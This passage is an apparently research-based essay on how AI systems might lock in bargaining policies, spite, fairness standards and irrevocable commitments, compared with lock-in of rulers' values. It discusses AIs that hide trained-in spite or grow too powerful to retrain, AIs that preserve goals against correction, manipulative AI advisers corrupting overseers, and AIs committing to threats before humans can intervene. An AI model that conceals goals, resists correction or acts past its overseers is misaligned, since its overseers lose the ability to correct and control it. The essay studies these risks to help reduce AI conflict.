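Two developers could each train a system that bargains well, and the two systems could still fail to reach a deal with each other. Stefan Torges, in *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict* (2021), attributes this to training. A system that fails to reach agreements during training will usually get less reward, so it learns to agree with the kinds of counterpart it meets there, and another developer's system may be quite different from those.

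Two AIs may disagree about which agreements are acceptable. In a standard game called Bach or Stravinsky, two people want to go to a concert together, but one prefers Bach and the other Stravinsky. In Torges's version, they get more total enjoyment from the Stravinsky concert, but their enjoyment is more equal at the Bach concert. If one AI has learned to maximise the total and the other to prefer equality, they will go to different concerts, which is worse for both than going together.

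Separately trained systems may also have different priors, the beliefs they start with before they see any evidence about the other side. One AI may think its threat is credible while the other takes it for a bluff. Torges says these beliefs could depend on the random initial weights of a neural network, or on which other agents happened to be in the training environment. More experience might not make their beliefs converge, because the same past behaviour can fit several theories about what an opponent will do in a new situation. Something similar may happen with people, whose offers in bargaining experiments vary with the culture they grew up in.

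An AI might reject an unfair offer even if it knew that rejection meant war, because a commitment to reject such offers protects an agent from exploitation, according to Torges. An AI could acquire this commitment in a training environment that resembles evolution, or by imitating humans who have it. Its overseers could also build it in as part of a commitment race.

These incompatibilities can arise without anyone intending them, and a developer that tests its system only against its own agents may never see them. Torges suggests running tournaments between different labs' systems to find them. He also thinks trial and error might work. If early systems from two labs worked badly together, each lab could adjust its own until they worked well together. He expects this to depend on how fast and how smoothly AI develops. Developers can retrain a system before deployment, so this kind of hardening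 happens only if a developer doesn't test for incompatibilities or the first serious failure is so damaging that nobody can try again.

### Preferences selected by competition

Training could also make AI systems want to harm their rivals, as Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni argue in *When does technical work to reduce AGI conflict make a difference?* (2022). They call such tendencies conflict-seeking preferences. In one of their examples, two AI systems guard vaults in a shared environment, and the overseers repeatedly keep the system with the higher reward. Each system can improve its chances of being kept by doing its own job better or by making the other do worse.

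Suppose a system can earn 10 points and leave its rival with 10, or earn 8 and cut its rival down to 5. A developer who kept whichever system won would favour the second strategy, even though both systems do worse, while one who looked only at each system's own score would favour the first. After many rounds of keeping the winner, the surviving system might value its rival's losses for their own sake.

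Competitive training could produce spite alongside many different goals, so the argument does not depend on predicting which goals an AI will develop. Similarly, someone watching human evolution might not have guessed exactly what people would come to care about, but could have predicted from the competition between them that they would sometimes want to harm or help each other. Clifton and his co-authors acknowledge that spite matters most if it extends to any opponent, not just the one in training. They think this is more likely if a system trains in several environments that reward spite, because a general rule of harming any opponent is simpler than a separate rule for each.

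The tendency hardens later, if the system begins to understand its training and behaves well mainly to get through it. From then on, developers may reward cooperative behaviour without changing the underlying goal. Clifton and his co-authors therefore recommend that, early in training, developers avoid competitive rewards and reward prosocial behaviour. They say this might help, but they don't estimate how often ordinary training would produce lasting spite, which is partly a question for experiments.

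If spite did survive, greater intelligence would not remove it, whereas the AI itself would have some reason to correct a wrong belief.

### Overseers who cannot step in

An intent-aligned AI that bargains badly or misreads its overseers could still check with them before doing anything irreversible, and so avoid a war they would reject. Such a war would happen only if consultation also failed.

Consultation could fail if the overseers have already delegated control. A government that expects a rival to act within seconds might let its AI respond without approval, and the AI might make a binding threat before anyone could object. Consultation could also fail if the overseers' judgement has been corrupted. If they rely on AI advisers for help with a bargaining problem, a subtle mistake or a manipulative argument could lead them to approve a conflict they would once have rejected.

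Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni define a conflict as unendorsed if the human principal, reflecting at the time the AI was deployed, would not have endorsed it. This covers a war authorised by corrupted overseers, which a test based only on last-minute human approval would miss. The definition also allows for overseers who are unsure how they want to approach bargaining. They may know how bad they would find a war but not have decided how much risk of war to accept for a better deal.

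A government can in principle take back authority it has delegated to an AI, but it may not dare to while its rival still lets an AI decide. Corrupted judgement is worse in one respect, because the people who would have to correct the mistake no longer recognise it.

### Would capable AIs avoid or repair these mistakes?

DiGiovanni thinks smart agents will probably avoid catastrophic conflict, although he rejects several popular arguments for being sure of it. More capable AIs could have better ways to reveal information and make credible promises. They could consult their overseers, and aligned AI assistants could do much of the research on bargaining before the most dangerous disputes arise. Because of this last possibility, Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni recommend leaving some questions to future assistants and concentrating for now on how to use those assistants well.

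However, the assistants would have to be good at the right kind of reasoning and arrive in time. In April 2026, the Center on Long-Term Risk reported that the models it had tried were mostly poor at conceptual reasoning about one of its main proposals for reducing conflict, even when given substantial context. The models did help with some tasks, and the Center thought the number of such tasks might grow quickly. Its evidence was anecdotal and is a poor guide to what later models will be able to do.

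Better commitments solve some problems. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, where two players each gain by cheating but do better if both cooperate than if both cheat, an AI could promise to cooperate only if its opponent runs the same program. DiGiovanni calls the dilemma a collective action problem because both players already agree on the outcome they want. In a bargaining problem, the players want different outcomes, so improving everyone's abilities might not resolve the disagreement and might make it easier to commit to one side of it.

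One common proposal is to make a fair demand and reject unfair ones more often the more unfair they are. In the game above, an AI might accept a demand for 60 only 80% of the time. Its opponent would then get 48 on average, less than the 50 it would get by asking for an equal split. This removes the incentive to demand 60, but only for an opponent that takes the policy into account. If the opponent has already committed to 60 without doing so, one dispute in five still ends in a fight.

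DiGiovanni doubts that we can rely on all sufficiently capable AIs to adopt the same fair policy. Capable reasoners may converge on the best methods for many problems, but the best way to bargain depends on the opponent, so AIs that have dealt with different opponents may learn different methods. Even two AIs that accept the same theory of rational choice may model the situation differently or find different evidence important. AIs may also have to make high-stakes decisions long before they reach the limits of intelligence.

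Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed a way for two AIs to handle disagreements about fairness. One AI starts with the outcome it considers fair, say 100 points for each side. It then offers 98 for itself and 99 for the other, then 96 and 98, and so on. The other AI does the same from its own starting point, and they stop when their offers meet. Both lose a little, but neither gains by inventing a more selfish standard.

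DiGiovanni replies with an example involving an aligned AI called Friendly and a misaligned one called Clippy. Clippy expects Friendly to back down without such a procedure, and it doesn't mind a conflict very much. It also fears that Friendly will demand more once the procedure has made a disastrous conflict unlikely, so it refuses to take part. Friendly could promise not to raise its demands, but it would have to prove what it would have demanded if Clippy had refused. DiGiovanni thinks Clippy is probably too confident that Friendly will yield, but he argues that being intelligent doesn't rule out this confidence.

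Another suggestion is that AIs could become "updateless", which roughly means following the policy that a wiser version of their past self would have wanted, without reacting to information that would weaken their bargaining position. This might prevent commitments that overlook an obvious alternative. However, two updateless AIs would again be playing a game of Chicken in which each ignores what it learns about the other's demands.

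Two AIs might also recover from a first failure by returning to negotiations after a limited war, as states often do. Torges accepts this, but notes that highly destructive weapons or irrevocable commitments could make such a recovery impossible.

### The regress of bargaining standards

Torges argues that if two AIs use incompatible standards of fairness, agreeing on a single standard is another bargaining problem. Any standard they choose will favour one of them, and so will any method of choosing between standards, which is why he describes these as incompatibility problems "all the way down".

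The earlier split between A and B illustrates his point. A would lose about 17 units by agreeing to use the Nash solution, and B would lose the same by agreeing to use Kalai-Smorodinsky. They could choose the midpoint, but that is a third standard, and A might think that its own standard deserves more weight. If training has fixed these preferences, the AIs may have very little room to compromise.

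The regress shows that AIs can't count on escaping the problem by discussing it at a higher level, but they might still escape it. Two AIs that fear a terrible war might accept a coin toss between their standards without first agreeing on a theory that justifies coin tosses. Torges thinks many agents may be reasonable enough to deliberate their way to a standard that both sides can live with, though he doubts that training is guaranteed to produce such agents. He also argues that today's developers have an advantage over their successors, because they don't yet know which standard would benefit them.

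### Can a superintelligence easily solve commitment races?

The online post *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) argues against the idea that AIs have to commit in a hurry. It describes artificial superintelligences (ASIs) in distant parts of the universe that bargain by simulating each other. Each ASI can think for as long as it likes, provided that it commits before it simulates the other side. Almost the only other limit is that its reasoning must not become too elaborate for anyone else to simulate.

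Each AI still has to guess what the other will demand, so the author proposes a rule to limit the damage from small mistakes. If both commit to demanding 51 per cent of a pie, each destroys whatever the other takes above 49 per cent. Each then destroys a further half a per cent of the pie from the other's share for every 1 per cent by which its own share falls short of 51. Both end up with 47 per cent, a modest loss. Larger mistakes do much more damage under this rule. If both demanded 60 per cent, each would end up with 20. The author expects superintelligences to guess well enough to avoid this.

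The author soon became less confident, and in a note added in April 2025 gave the solution a 75 per cent chance of working. It could fail if an AI accidentally imagined its opponent accurately enough for the opponent to influence it. Three days later, the author reported a potentially fatal flaw. An AI could add an exception that lets it yield to any opponent that had made itself immovable before it could have foreseen the exception. If many AIs did this, becoming immovable early would be an advantage again, even though each exception seems harmless because it can't have tempted the opponents it covers to become immovable. The author still thinks that the rule for limiting damage might work.

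Even if the original argument had held up, it would apply best to superintelligences with plenty of time and no contact. Two AI systems on Earth could face deadlines unrelated to simulation, such as when a rival is about to seize the disputed resource or a government wants an answer by morning. The proposed solution also has to be in place before the systems make commitments, and the worry about early hardening is that they may commit before anybody has worked it out.

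### Safe Pareto improvements

In a safe Pareto improvement (SPI), the AIs keep their original demands but change what happens if those demands clash, so they don't have to settle what is fair. Oesterheld and Conitzer introduced the idea in 2022. In the Center on Long-Term Risk's version, let *p* be the list of programs that the agents will use to bargain, and let *u*ᵢ(*p*) be the payoff to agent *i*. A change *f* is an SPI for a set of such lists if *u*ᵢ(*f*(*p*)) ≥ *u*ᵢ(*p*) for every agent and every list in the set.

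For example, two AIs could honour the outcome of a simulated war instead of fighting a real one. In the game above, they get nothing if both demand 60. If the simulated war gave each of them 30 instead, both would be better off without either lowering its demand.

A surrogate goal does something similar for threats. An AI's designers give it a new goal that they don't otherwise care about, such as preventing the destruction of a worthless object. The AI gives in to threats against the object as often as it would have given in to equally credible threats against what its designers value. If destroying the object takes slightly fewer resources than carrying out the original threat, a threatener will prefer to threaten the object.

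For instance, suppose the AI gives in to 70 per cent of threats, with or without the surrogate goal. If the threatener carries out the original threat, it loses 10 and the AI's designers lose 100. If it destroys the object instead, it loses 9 and the designers lose nothing. The surrogate goal therefore reduces the average loss from carrying out threats from 3 to 2.7 for the threatener and from 30 to zero for the designers. The threatener still wins the same concessions at the designers' expense, so a surrogate goal makes failed threats less harmful but does not end extortion.

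A renegotiation program applies the same principle to negotiations in general. It follows its original strategy unless both sides have such a program and their demands lead to conflict. Both programs then propose outcomes that are better for everyone, and they adopt one if their proposals match. In the Center's example, two AIs negotiate over the values of a successor. One demands a 50 per cent share, and the other demands 80 per cent and will set off a doomsday device if refused. With renegotiation programs, they make the same demands and still fail to agree, but they fight for control without setting off the device, which would be a great improvement.

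AIs might not want to take part in an SPI, even if it would benefit everyone for a given set of demands. When fights become less damaging, demanding more becomes more tempting. In the game above, raising the payoff from a clash from 0 to 30 makes committing worthwhile as long as the chance that the other side commits is below 50 per cent, up from 20 per cent. An AI that expects its rival to respond by demanding more may refuse the SPI. The two sides could also insist on different SPIs, which would bring back the original disagreement in a new form.

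DiGiovanni and colleagues' *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) offers a partial solution for AIs that can read each other's programs. Macé and colleagues explain in *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* (2024) that sufficiently transparent agents can have individual reasons to adopt strategies that limit their losses. The method leaves no agent worse off than if it had fully accepted the other's demands. In the worked game, each AI would get at least 40 after a clash. Each AI offers only fallback outcomes that are no better for its rival than accepting the rival's demands in full, so the rival can't use the fallback to get more than it demanded.

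In the simple game, though, committing to 60 would never do worse than staying flexible if 40 were guaranteed. The proposal therefore needs some assurance that the SPI won't inflate demands. One condition is that an AI must demand the same amount whether or not its rival takes part. A stricter one is that it must demand what it would have demanded had it known in advance that the rival would refuse. An AI that always demands 60, but would have demanded 50 with that knowledge, meets the first condition and fails the second. The Center on Long-Term Risk has not settled which one rivals would require.

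The 2024 result also assumes that the AIs commit independently of each other and can verify how each other's programs would have responded to different commitments. It assumes, too, that an AI doesn't expect rivals that refuse the SPI to punish it for taking part. The Center says unpublished work suggests the main argument may hold without independent commitments, but the Center still has to check this more precisely.

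### How AIs could lose the option

SPIs benefit all sides, so even a misaligned AI would have little reason to sabotage research on them. The Center on Long-Term Risk expects AIs to use SPIs by default, but it worries that an AI, or a person working with it, could mistakenly rule them out first.

A tendency towards conflict could harden early through incentives. An AI might make a crude commitment that gives its rivals no reason to cooperate, or wait too long to adopt a safe Pareto improvement (SPI) and find it less attractive once the other side has moved. Timing may matter especially for surrogate goals, which arguably work only if an AI adopts them before making other bargaining commitments.

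A tendency towards conflict could also harden early because a developer's rule prevents an AI from carrying out an SPI. The Center gives the example of a rule that forbids an AI to change its values without human approval. The rule is meant to guard against misalignment, but if a war between AIs killed everyone who could give approval, the surviving AI would be unable to adopt a surrogate goal for its later dealings. The Center suggests an exception for surrogate goals when the AI cannot consult humans, and believes this would add very little misalignment risk. Some developers may disagree, because the AI would have to judge for itself whether anyone was still available to ask.

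These cases show that a precaution against one bad outcome could help lock in another, but not how common such mistakes would be. The Center plans to test whether current models recommend commitments that rule out SPIs, but it is unsure how far the results will apply to future systems. It also warns that training AIs to be cautious about all commitments could backfire by delaying the ones that make SPIs possible. An AI that never loses the option of using SPIs might still use them too late, after a conflict has begun.

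## Which mechanisms do the two claims share?

An AI that protects its values from change would protect only some parts of its bargaining policy. It would defend spite as it defends any other value, but it would want to get rid of a strategy that kept leading to wars. Neither literature compares the two kinds of lock-in part by part, so this comparison rests on inferences from arguments made for other purposes.

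### Goal preservation

Steve Omohundro in 2008 and Nick Bostrom in 2012 argued that almost any capable agent has a reason to keep its goals, because it has to judge any change to them by the goals it has now. In Omohundro's example, an agent that loves books would hate to become one that enjoys burning them, even though the altered agent would be content.

This gives the AI staff of a stable institution a motive to use the copying and drift control that the Forethought paper describes, but it does not show that they would succeed. If learning gradually alters an AI's goals, the AI may never notice a change it would have rejected.

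The argument applies to final goals, which an agent pursues for their own sake, and gives no reason to keep a means that works badly. If a government finds that its border patrols provoke attacks, its wish to keep its people safe is a reason to change the patrols.

Omohundro and Bostrom both allowed for exceptions, some of which concern bargaining. Omohundro noted that an agent might rewrite its goals to make its threats credible. Bostrom noted that an agent might come to value keeping promises for its own sake, so that others could trust it. Such an agent changes its goals because it expects the change to serve its old ones. It then has the same reason to keep the new goals as it had to keep the old ones.

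### Spite, fairness and strategy

In the territorial dispute, war would leave North with 40 and South with 20. If North is spiteful and counts each unit South gets as a loss of half a unit, it values war at 30. If South offers it 45 and keeps 55, North values the deal at only 17.5, so it prefers to fight. Without spite, North would accept and end up with 45 instead of 40. But the spiteful North has a reason to refuse to have its spite removed, because the peaceful outcome is worse by its present values.

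South might still be able to make a deal in which North gives up its spite. If South offered 60 on the condition that North verifiably did so, North would value that outcome at 40 and should agree. Because of goal preservation, removing spite takes a large concession, but it is not always impossible.

Spite also has fewer defenders than a regime's values. Founders who want their values to last will fund an institution to preserve those values, and their AI systems will help. If an AI picked up spite by accident in training, its overseers would probably want to remove it, and only the AI would want to keep it. The spite would last if the AI hid it or became too powerful to retrain. The exception is when a ruler is spiteful, because the ruler's AI might preserve that spite along with the ruler's other values.

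An AI can value a fairness standard for its own sake or use it as a means to other goals. Suppose somebody shows the AI that a different standard would get it more of everything else it wants, with fewer wars. If it treats its present standard as a means, it has a reason to switch. If it values that kind of fairness for its own sake, it may keep the standard and accept the extra wars.

An ordinary mistake in strategy should be the easiest fault to correct. The value claim depends on such corrections, since an institution that could not learn from its mistakes would probably not last for millions of years. A competent AI that protects its goals would also look for better ways to achieve them, which counts against the bargaining claim. It could still keep a bad strategy if it has already bound itself to one, never sees the relevant evidence, or judges new strategies by a faulty method.

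### Commitments

A commitment is a means to an end, but revising it can make it useless. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz uses "committing" for what other philosophers call binding, in which a person effectively turns their future self into an automaton that carries out the plan without making any decision. If the future self could reconsider, a rival would have less reason to give way.

Leaving some room for correction can even backfire. In the earlier game, two AIs split 100 units, each can commit to demanding 60, and both get nothing if both commit. If each AI instead has an independent 50 per cent chance of backing down after such a clash, only a quarter of clashes end in a fight. If one AI backs down, it gets 40 and the other gets 60, and if both do, they split the units equally.

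But a clash is now worth 37.5 on average to each AI, almost as much as the 40 it would get by staying flexible. Committing is therefore the better choice as long as the chance that the other AI commits is below 80 per cent, compared with 20 per cent in the original game. If each AI commits with a probability of 80 per cent, 16 per cent of disputes end in a fight, compared with 4 per cent when neither could back down. The average payoff falls from 48 to 42.

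The result changes if each AI wrongly believes that the other has only a 10 per cent chance of committing. Both then commit, whether or not they can back down. They always fight if they can't back down, and fight a quarter of the time if they can. So in this game, being able to back down helps AIs that underestimate each other's chance of committing and hurts those that judge it accurately.

Designers could instead let only the overseers release an AI from its commitment. The Forethought paper describes a similar arrangement for institutions, in which only certain people's decisions could change an institution's values. An institution without rivals might safely allow this. But in a dispute, the rival would have reason to pressure whoever could cancel the AI's commitment, so the AI might bargain better if nobody could.

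A commitment can deter others only if they know about it, but a value can have lasting effects even if it is kept secret. A ruler's secret love of gardens, for example, can shape a country for centuries. An AI may also lose its reason to keep a commitment when the dispute ends, although an automaton would carry it out anyway.

When an AI binds itself by changing what it or a successor wants, there is almost no difference between a value and a commitment, so bargaining lock-in and value lock-in work through the same mechanism. DiGiovanni, in *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, counts changes to an agent's values as commitments. For example, an AI might make a threat credible by building a successor that wants to punish anyone who refuses its demands. The builder could give an instruction to punish an expiry date, but a successor that values punishment has a reason to resist any change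 to that value, even if its builder regrets the threat.

Goal preservation could also hinder useful changes, such as adopting a surrogate goal. DiGiovanni notes that an AI can get a similar benefit without broadly changing its preferences if it just responds to threats against a harmless target as it would to equally credible threats against its real goals. A rule that protected the AI's values but let it change how it responds to threats might therefore do less damage than a ban on changing either.

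### Beliefs that never meet the evidence

An AI's own strategy can hide the evidence that it is wrong about a rival, even though it has no reason to keep a false belief. Suppose a rival repeatedly demands 30 units and threatens to destroy 100 if the AI refuses. The AI thinks the rival would carry out half of these threats, so it expects to lose 50 on average by refusing and hands over the 30 each time. In fact, the rival would carry out only one threat in ten, so the AI would lose only 10 on average by refusing. As long as the AI keeps giving in, it learns nothing about what would happen if it refused.

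If the AI expects many more demands, it might refuse a few to see what happens. It estimates that each refusal costs 20 more than paying, but what it learns could save it far more. Such a test makes much less sense if the threat is nuclear war.

The opposite mistake, expecting rivals to back down when they won't, can also last a long time. If an aggressive AI's first few rivals are weak, each dispute will seem to confirm its belief. The first strong evidence against that belief might be an irreversible war. Small early disputes with varied opponents would help, because the AI could discover its mistake through losses it could recover from.

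An AI may have evidence and choose not to use it. DiGiovanni suggests that an AI might base its demands on a crude fact about its rival, such as whether the rival uses safe Pareto improvements at all, in case the rival could exploit a more precise assessment.

Both claims involve deliberate ignorance, but it is far easier to sustain in bargaining. The bargaining AI only has to avoid the facts until it has made its commitment, while an institution that shields its AI systems from unsettling arguments has to keep doing so for as long as it wants its values to last.

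### Attitudes to decision theory

A decision theory is an account of how an agent should choose. Causal decision theory recommends the act that will cause the best results. Some rival theories also take into account what an agent's choice implies about others who reason in the same way. DiGiovanni asks how AIs' attitudes to these theories might affect their willingness to use safe Pareto improvements. He cites Cooper and co-authors for the claim that such attitudes "aren't self-correcting". He therefore asks whether later AIs' incentives could depend on the attitudes of earlier AIs and humans, even if nothing has locked those attitudes in.

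*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015) describes one way that self-correction can fail, in response to the objection that an intelligent system would find and repair the flaws in its own way of making decisions. This argument is older than the one by Cooper and co-authors and may differ from it.

Suppose an AI and its exact copy can each pay 1 unit to give the other 3. If both pay, each gains 2. Under CDT, neither pays, because neither can cause the other to pay, so both gain nothing. Before it is copied, the AI has a reason to stop using CDT, because the copy will inherit the change. Once the copy exists, the AI no longer has a reason under CDT to change, because CDT treats the two as causally independent and doesn't account for the fact that if one changed itself, the other would too.

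Even a change made in time would be only a partial repair. CDT recommends switching to a rule under which the AI always does what would have been best given the causal relationships at the time of the change. Under this rule, the AI takes account of copies made after the change, but not of copies that already existed. Two AIs that start with the same theory could therefore end up with different rules just because they modified themselves at different times.

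The paper also gives an example about threats. A researcher has obtained an AI's original source code and can release a virus that would cost each of them $150 million unless the AI pays $100 million. The researcher will release it only if confident that the AI will pay, so an AI that would predictably refuse is safe. The AI has a chance to modify itself before the researcher decides, but the researcher bases the prediction on the code obtained earlier, which the AI can no longer change. An AI that uses CDT therefore sees no benefit in becoming one that refuses. It pays the researcher, and so does an AI that uses any rule a CDT agent would choose to replace CDT with.

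If this is a flaw, it is a flaw in the AI's method of pursuing its values, but it could persist the way a value does. The AI has no goal of preserving a bad method, but it uses that method to decide whether the method needs changing. Each payment looks correct when judged by that method, so a review of past decisions would not reveal the problem.

Some philosophers would deny that anything needs correcting. *Functional Decision Theory* (2017) argues that a correct theory should endorse its own use, and that causal decision theory fails this test because it advises agents to replace it. But the paper also reports that some causal decision theorists, including Burgess and Joyce, accept this inconsistency over time as rational. They could say that the AI in the blackmail case is unlucky to face someone who rewards a different kind of agent. An AI persuaded by them would keep its theory after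 careful reflection, rather than because it had failed to notice a mistake.

An AI might also change its theory for reasons that don't come from the theory. Some human philosophers change their minds after comparing arguments and examples, and an AI trained to reason this way might do the same. Early training would still matter, because it would influence which arguments the AI found convincing and whether it acted on them.

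Supporters of work in this area disagree about its urgency. A funding appeal on Manifund, a site where donors support research projects, says there might be important path dependence in which decision theory future AIs end up with, and that the work cannot be left for humans to do later with AI help. DiGiovanni treats the questions about decision theory as less tractable or less urgent than keeping safe Pareto improvements available, and plans to hand those questions to AI research assistants. The appeal was seeking money for the work, and its claim about path dependence is tentative.

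### Disclosure methods as technical standards

An AI's inability to prove its intentions could last even if nobody valued it and no theory recommended it. The economist W. Brian Arthur described a possible cause in his 1989 model of competing technologies, in which a technology becomes more attractive as more people adopt it. Small accidents in the order of adoption can then decide which technology wins, even if another is better.

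The same could happen with the methods that AI systems use to inspect each other, since an AI gains little from a proof that its counterparts can't check. Suppose developers can choose between full inspection and a certificate based on a few tests, and half prefer each method. A developer gets 10 units of benefit from its preferred method and 6 from the other, plus half a unit for each developer already using the method it chooses. Once either method is more than eight users ahead, every new developer will choose it, even those who prefer the other. If the two kinds of developer arrive in random order, one method will eventually get that far ahead.

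With these numbers, however, that would take 81 adoptions on average, and there may never be that many developers of the most powerful AI. If each existing user added three units instead of half a unit, a lead of two would be enough. The case for this kind of lock-in therefore depends on how much AI systems gain from using the same method as their counterparts, and on how hard it would be to support two methods at once.

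If certificates became the standard, AIs might be able to prove that they had passed certain tests but not how they would have bargained with a different rival. Some safe Pareto improvements need proof of the latter. DiGiovanni asks whether surrogate goals could avoid this need. If an AI adopted a surrogate goal and then took over all the bargaining, its rivals might only have to verify that its goal had changed, in which case a poor standard would do less harm.

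AI could also make standards easier to replace, for example by writing software that translates between them. Arthur's mechanism is a better explanation of why a poor design might spread than of why it would last for millions of years. Such a design could still last long enough to affect the first serious dispute.

### The opposite effects of competition

Competition threatens locked-in values because a group that devotes many resources to protecting them may lose to one that devotes more to growth. In bargaining, competition encourages AIs to commit themselves before a rival does. It is therefore harder to lock in one set of values in a world with several equal powers, but easier to lock in a bad threat.

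In *Decoupling deliberation from competition* (2021), Paul Christiano worries that competition could distort how people decide what they want. It can push them to delegate to whatever AI is available first, or to adopt the ideas that spread best. He hopes to separate deliberation from competition by giving people AI systems that compete faithfully on their behalf, so that they could take their time to think and still keep their share of power.

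The Forethought paper refers to the same idea when it considers how the world's values might stabilise with little deliberate effort. This might happen, perhaps without a dominant institution, if technology stopped advancing, people stopped dying, and anyone could cheaply align AI that competed equally well whatever its goals.

Christiano's proposal would do less to prevent bargaining lock-in. If people delegate competition to AI, their AI systems still have to decide how to answer threats. People might spend a century reflecting on their values while their AIs make irreversible commitments in the first week. To protect that reflection, they would also have to decide how their AIs may bargain, and do so before they had finished thinking about fairness.

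If competition ended, because one power became dominant or all the powers found a way to live together securely, locked-in values would become more secure. Nobody would have much reason to make new commitments against rivals, and mistaken beliefs about rivals would matter less. But a machine built to carry out an old threat might still do so, and a spiteful AI would still value its victims' losses. If the spiteful AI were the dominant power, its dominance would protect its spite along with its other values.

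### The mechanisms side by side

The table's answers for bargaining are inferences from the arguments above. The table treats attitudes to decision theory separately because they can affect every other part of a bargaining policy.

| What persists | What holds it in place | Who wants it to persist | How many powers it needs | What would undo it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rulers' values | Goal preservation, copying and drift control | The rulers, and AI systems that share their values | One dominant power, or several that are secure from each other | Unnoticed drift, a stronger rival, or rulers who change their minds and can still act on it |
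| Spite | Goal preservation | The spiteful AI, and perhaps a spiteful ruler | One to hold it, and at least one victim | Early retraining, or an offer good enough to buy it off |
| A fairness standard | Goal preservation if the AI values the standard for its own sake, and otherwise the hope that rivals will yield | The AI, and whoever the standard favours | At least two | A compromise, or evidence that another standard works better |
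| A commitment | The loss of credibility from revising it, or the goals of a successor | The AI that made it, and a successor that values carrying it out | At least two | A way to cancel it that rivals cannot exploit, or an agreed substitute for fighting |
| A false belief about a rival | A lack of evidence, or a refusal to look at it | Usually nobody | At least two | Reliable disclosure, or small disputes that test the belief |
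| An attitude to decision theory | The AI's use of its present theory to judge the alternatives | Perhaps nobody, or an AI that endorses the theory on reflection | One to hold it, and usually others for it to affect bargaining | Different training, or arguments that the AI accepts |
| A poor disclosure method | Increasing returns and the cost of switching | Usually nobody, apart from those who profit from it | Several users | Translation software, or a joint switch to a better method |

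## Can one kind of lock-in bring about the other?

Even a short-lived bargaining policy can have lasting effects. An AI system that bargains badly for a week could start a war that decides whose values survive. Value lock-in can also affect bargaining, because powers whose values never change may have the same disputes for as long as they exist.

### Temporary policies with permanent outcomes

Suppose two states each let an AI handle their dispute over mining rights on the Moon. Both AIs have irrevocably committed to demanding 60 per cent, so the states go to war. The war destroys both AIs within three days, so neither bargaining policy becomes permanent, but the war could still have permanent effects.

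The clearest example is extinction. Torges compares this danger to the Cuban Missile Crisis, when both governments came close to total nuclear war even though they would have seen it as a moral catastrophe and, he thinks, would probably have preferred complete surrender. Future wars could be more destructive. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) consider a catastrophic nuclear winter unlikely even after a full-scale exchange with today's arsenals, but much more likely if AI-driven industrial growth made those arsenals orders of magnitude bigger.

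Human extinction would partly be a change in whose values control the future, because others might take humanity's place. In his Forethought essay, MacAskill thinks it more likely than not that another species would eventually rebuild civilisation if humans died out but most other mammals survived. If all life on Earth ended, he gives aliens around a 50 per cent chance of eventually settling this part of the universe. A war that killed every human might also leave AI systems that carried on without them.

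Torges also warns that conflict could waste a significant fraction of the resources a civilisation might otherwise use in space. Most wartime losses are not permanent, though. An economy that doubled every year would take less than four years to recover from losing 90 per cent of its capital. The loss would be permanent only if the war destroyed something irreplaceable or left behind weapons that kept everyone out of a region.

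A victor could also entrench its values. In the territorial dispute between North and South, a settlement lets each country keep its own laws on its share of the land. If they fight to the end, only one set of laws survives, with a 60 per cent chance that it is North's. The winner could then build the kind of AI-run institution that Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman describe. If it did, a short war would have determined which values last for millions of years. This requires the winner to have reliably aligned AI and no rival strong enough to interfere.

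A bad bargaining policy could have a similar effect without a war. Suppose the major powers spend ten years dividing up the star systems, which are so easy to defend that the division is final. One power's AI gives up a tenth of its remaining share each time a rival makes a credible threat. After ten threats, that power has about 35 per cent of its original share, and adopting a better policy after the division would not win back the rest.

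Extortion may also favour some values over others. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that technologies useful for blackmail would disproportionately benefit reckless and callous groups, because a group that values many lives, including its own, cannot credibly threaten to destroy them. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* adds that people with the correct moral view may be less likely to threaten others. Such people could lose most of their resources even if nobody carried out a threat.

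### Treaties carried out by a joint successor

Successful bargaining can cause lock-in too. Instead of fighting, North and South could build a joint successor whose goal is to carry out a treaty between them. The treaty might give North 60 per cent of the land, ban certain weapons and forbid both countries from creating digital minds. MacAskill thinks two countries could want a treaty enforced by AGI because it would let them avoid the losses from war or economic conflict.

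The joint successor would have the usual reason to preserve its goal. If both countries later decided that digital minds were harmless, the successor might still enforce the ban, because its goal is the treaty as they signed it. A clause that seemed reasonable during the negotiations would then permanently restrict how people could live.

A permanent treaty could also preserve a temporary balance of power. As Forethought notes, the result of bargaining depends on how much power each side has and on what would happen without an agreement, and both can change over time. If North would win six wars in ten and the two sides share the gains from peace equally, a treaty signed today gives North 60 units of land and South 40. If South would catch up within ten years, a treaty reached then by the same method would give each side 50. A permanent treaty signed today would therefore give North ten extra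 units of land forever, even though its lead would have been temporary.

The countries could avoid some of this by allowing changes that both of them approve. When an AI makes a threat by itself, giving its overseers the power to cancel the threat invites the other side to pressure the overseers. A treaty that needs both countries' consent to change does not have this problem, because neither country can release itself. But allowing joint changes may weaken a treaty that relies on a punishment harmful to both sides. After a violation, both might prefer to cancel the punishment, and a country that expected this would have less reason to obey. So the countries might choose a treaty that they could never change, even together.

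Such a treaty could still be good for everyone it covers. *Convergence and Compromise* describes a hypothetical society in which most people want a pleasant future by ordinary standards, while a minority wants to create as much total wellbeing as possible. If the majority took the Milky Way and the minority took every other reachable galaxy, both groups could get nearly everything they wanted. A lasting agreement might protect this arrangement from later power struggles.

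### Irrevocable commitments

MacAskill and Moorhouse list treaties like these among the technologies that could lock in values. Their list has one entry for permanent AI values and another for "commitment technology", which covers verifiable limits on what two countries' automated militaries can do and independent "treaty bots" that enforce an agreement between the countries. They note that such agreements could persist indefinitely even if both sides came to regret them.

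They add that a country could bind itself without anyone else's agreement, for example by irrevocably committing to retaliate against an attack with weapons of mass destruction, even if retaliating would also hurt itself. The general literature on lock-in therefore already contains part of the bargaining claim, that AI could make a way of responding to rivals impossible to correct. CLR's work adds an explanation of why two agents might make commitments that lead to disaster when they meet.

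A retaliatory commitment could remain dangerous long after the rivalry that motivated it has ended. Suppose an automated system has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of mistaking an accident for an attack. The chance that it retaliates by mistake at least once in 500 years is about 39 per cent. By then, the country that built it might have been at peace with its old enemy for centuries. The bargaining policy would be long-lived, and the war it caused could have permanent effects.

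### Joint AI projects

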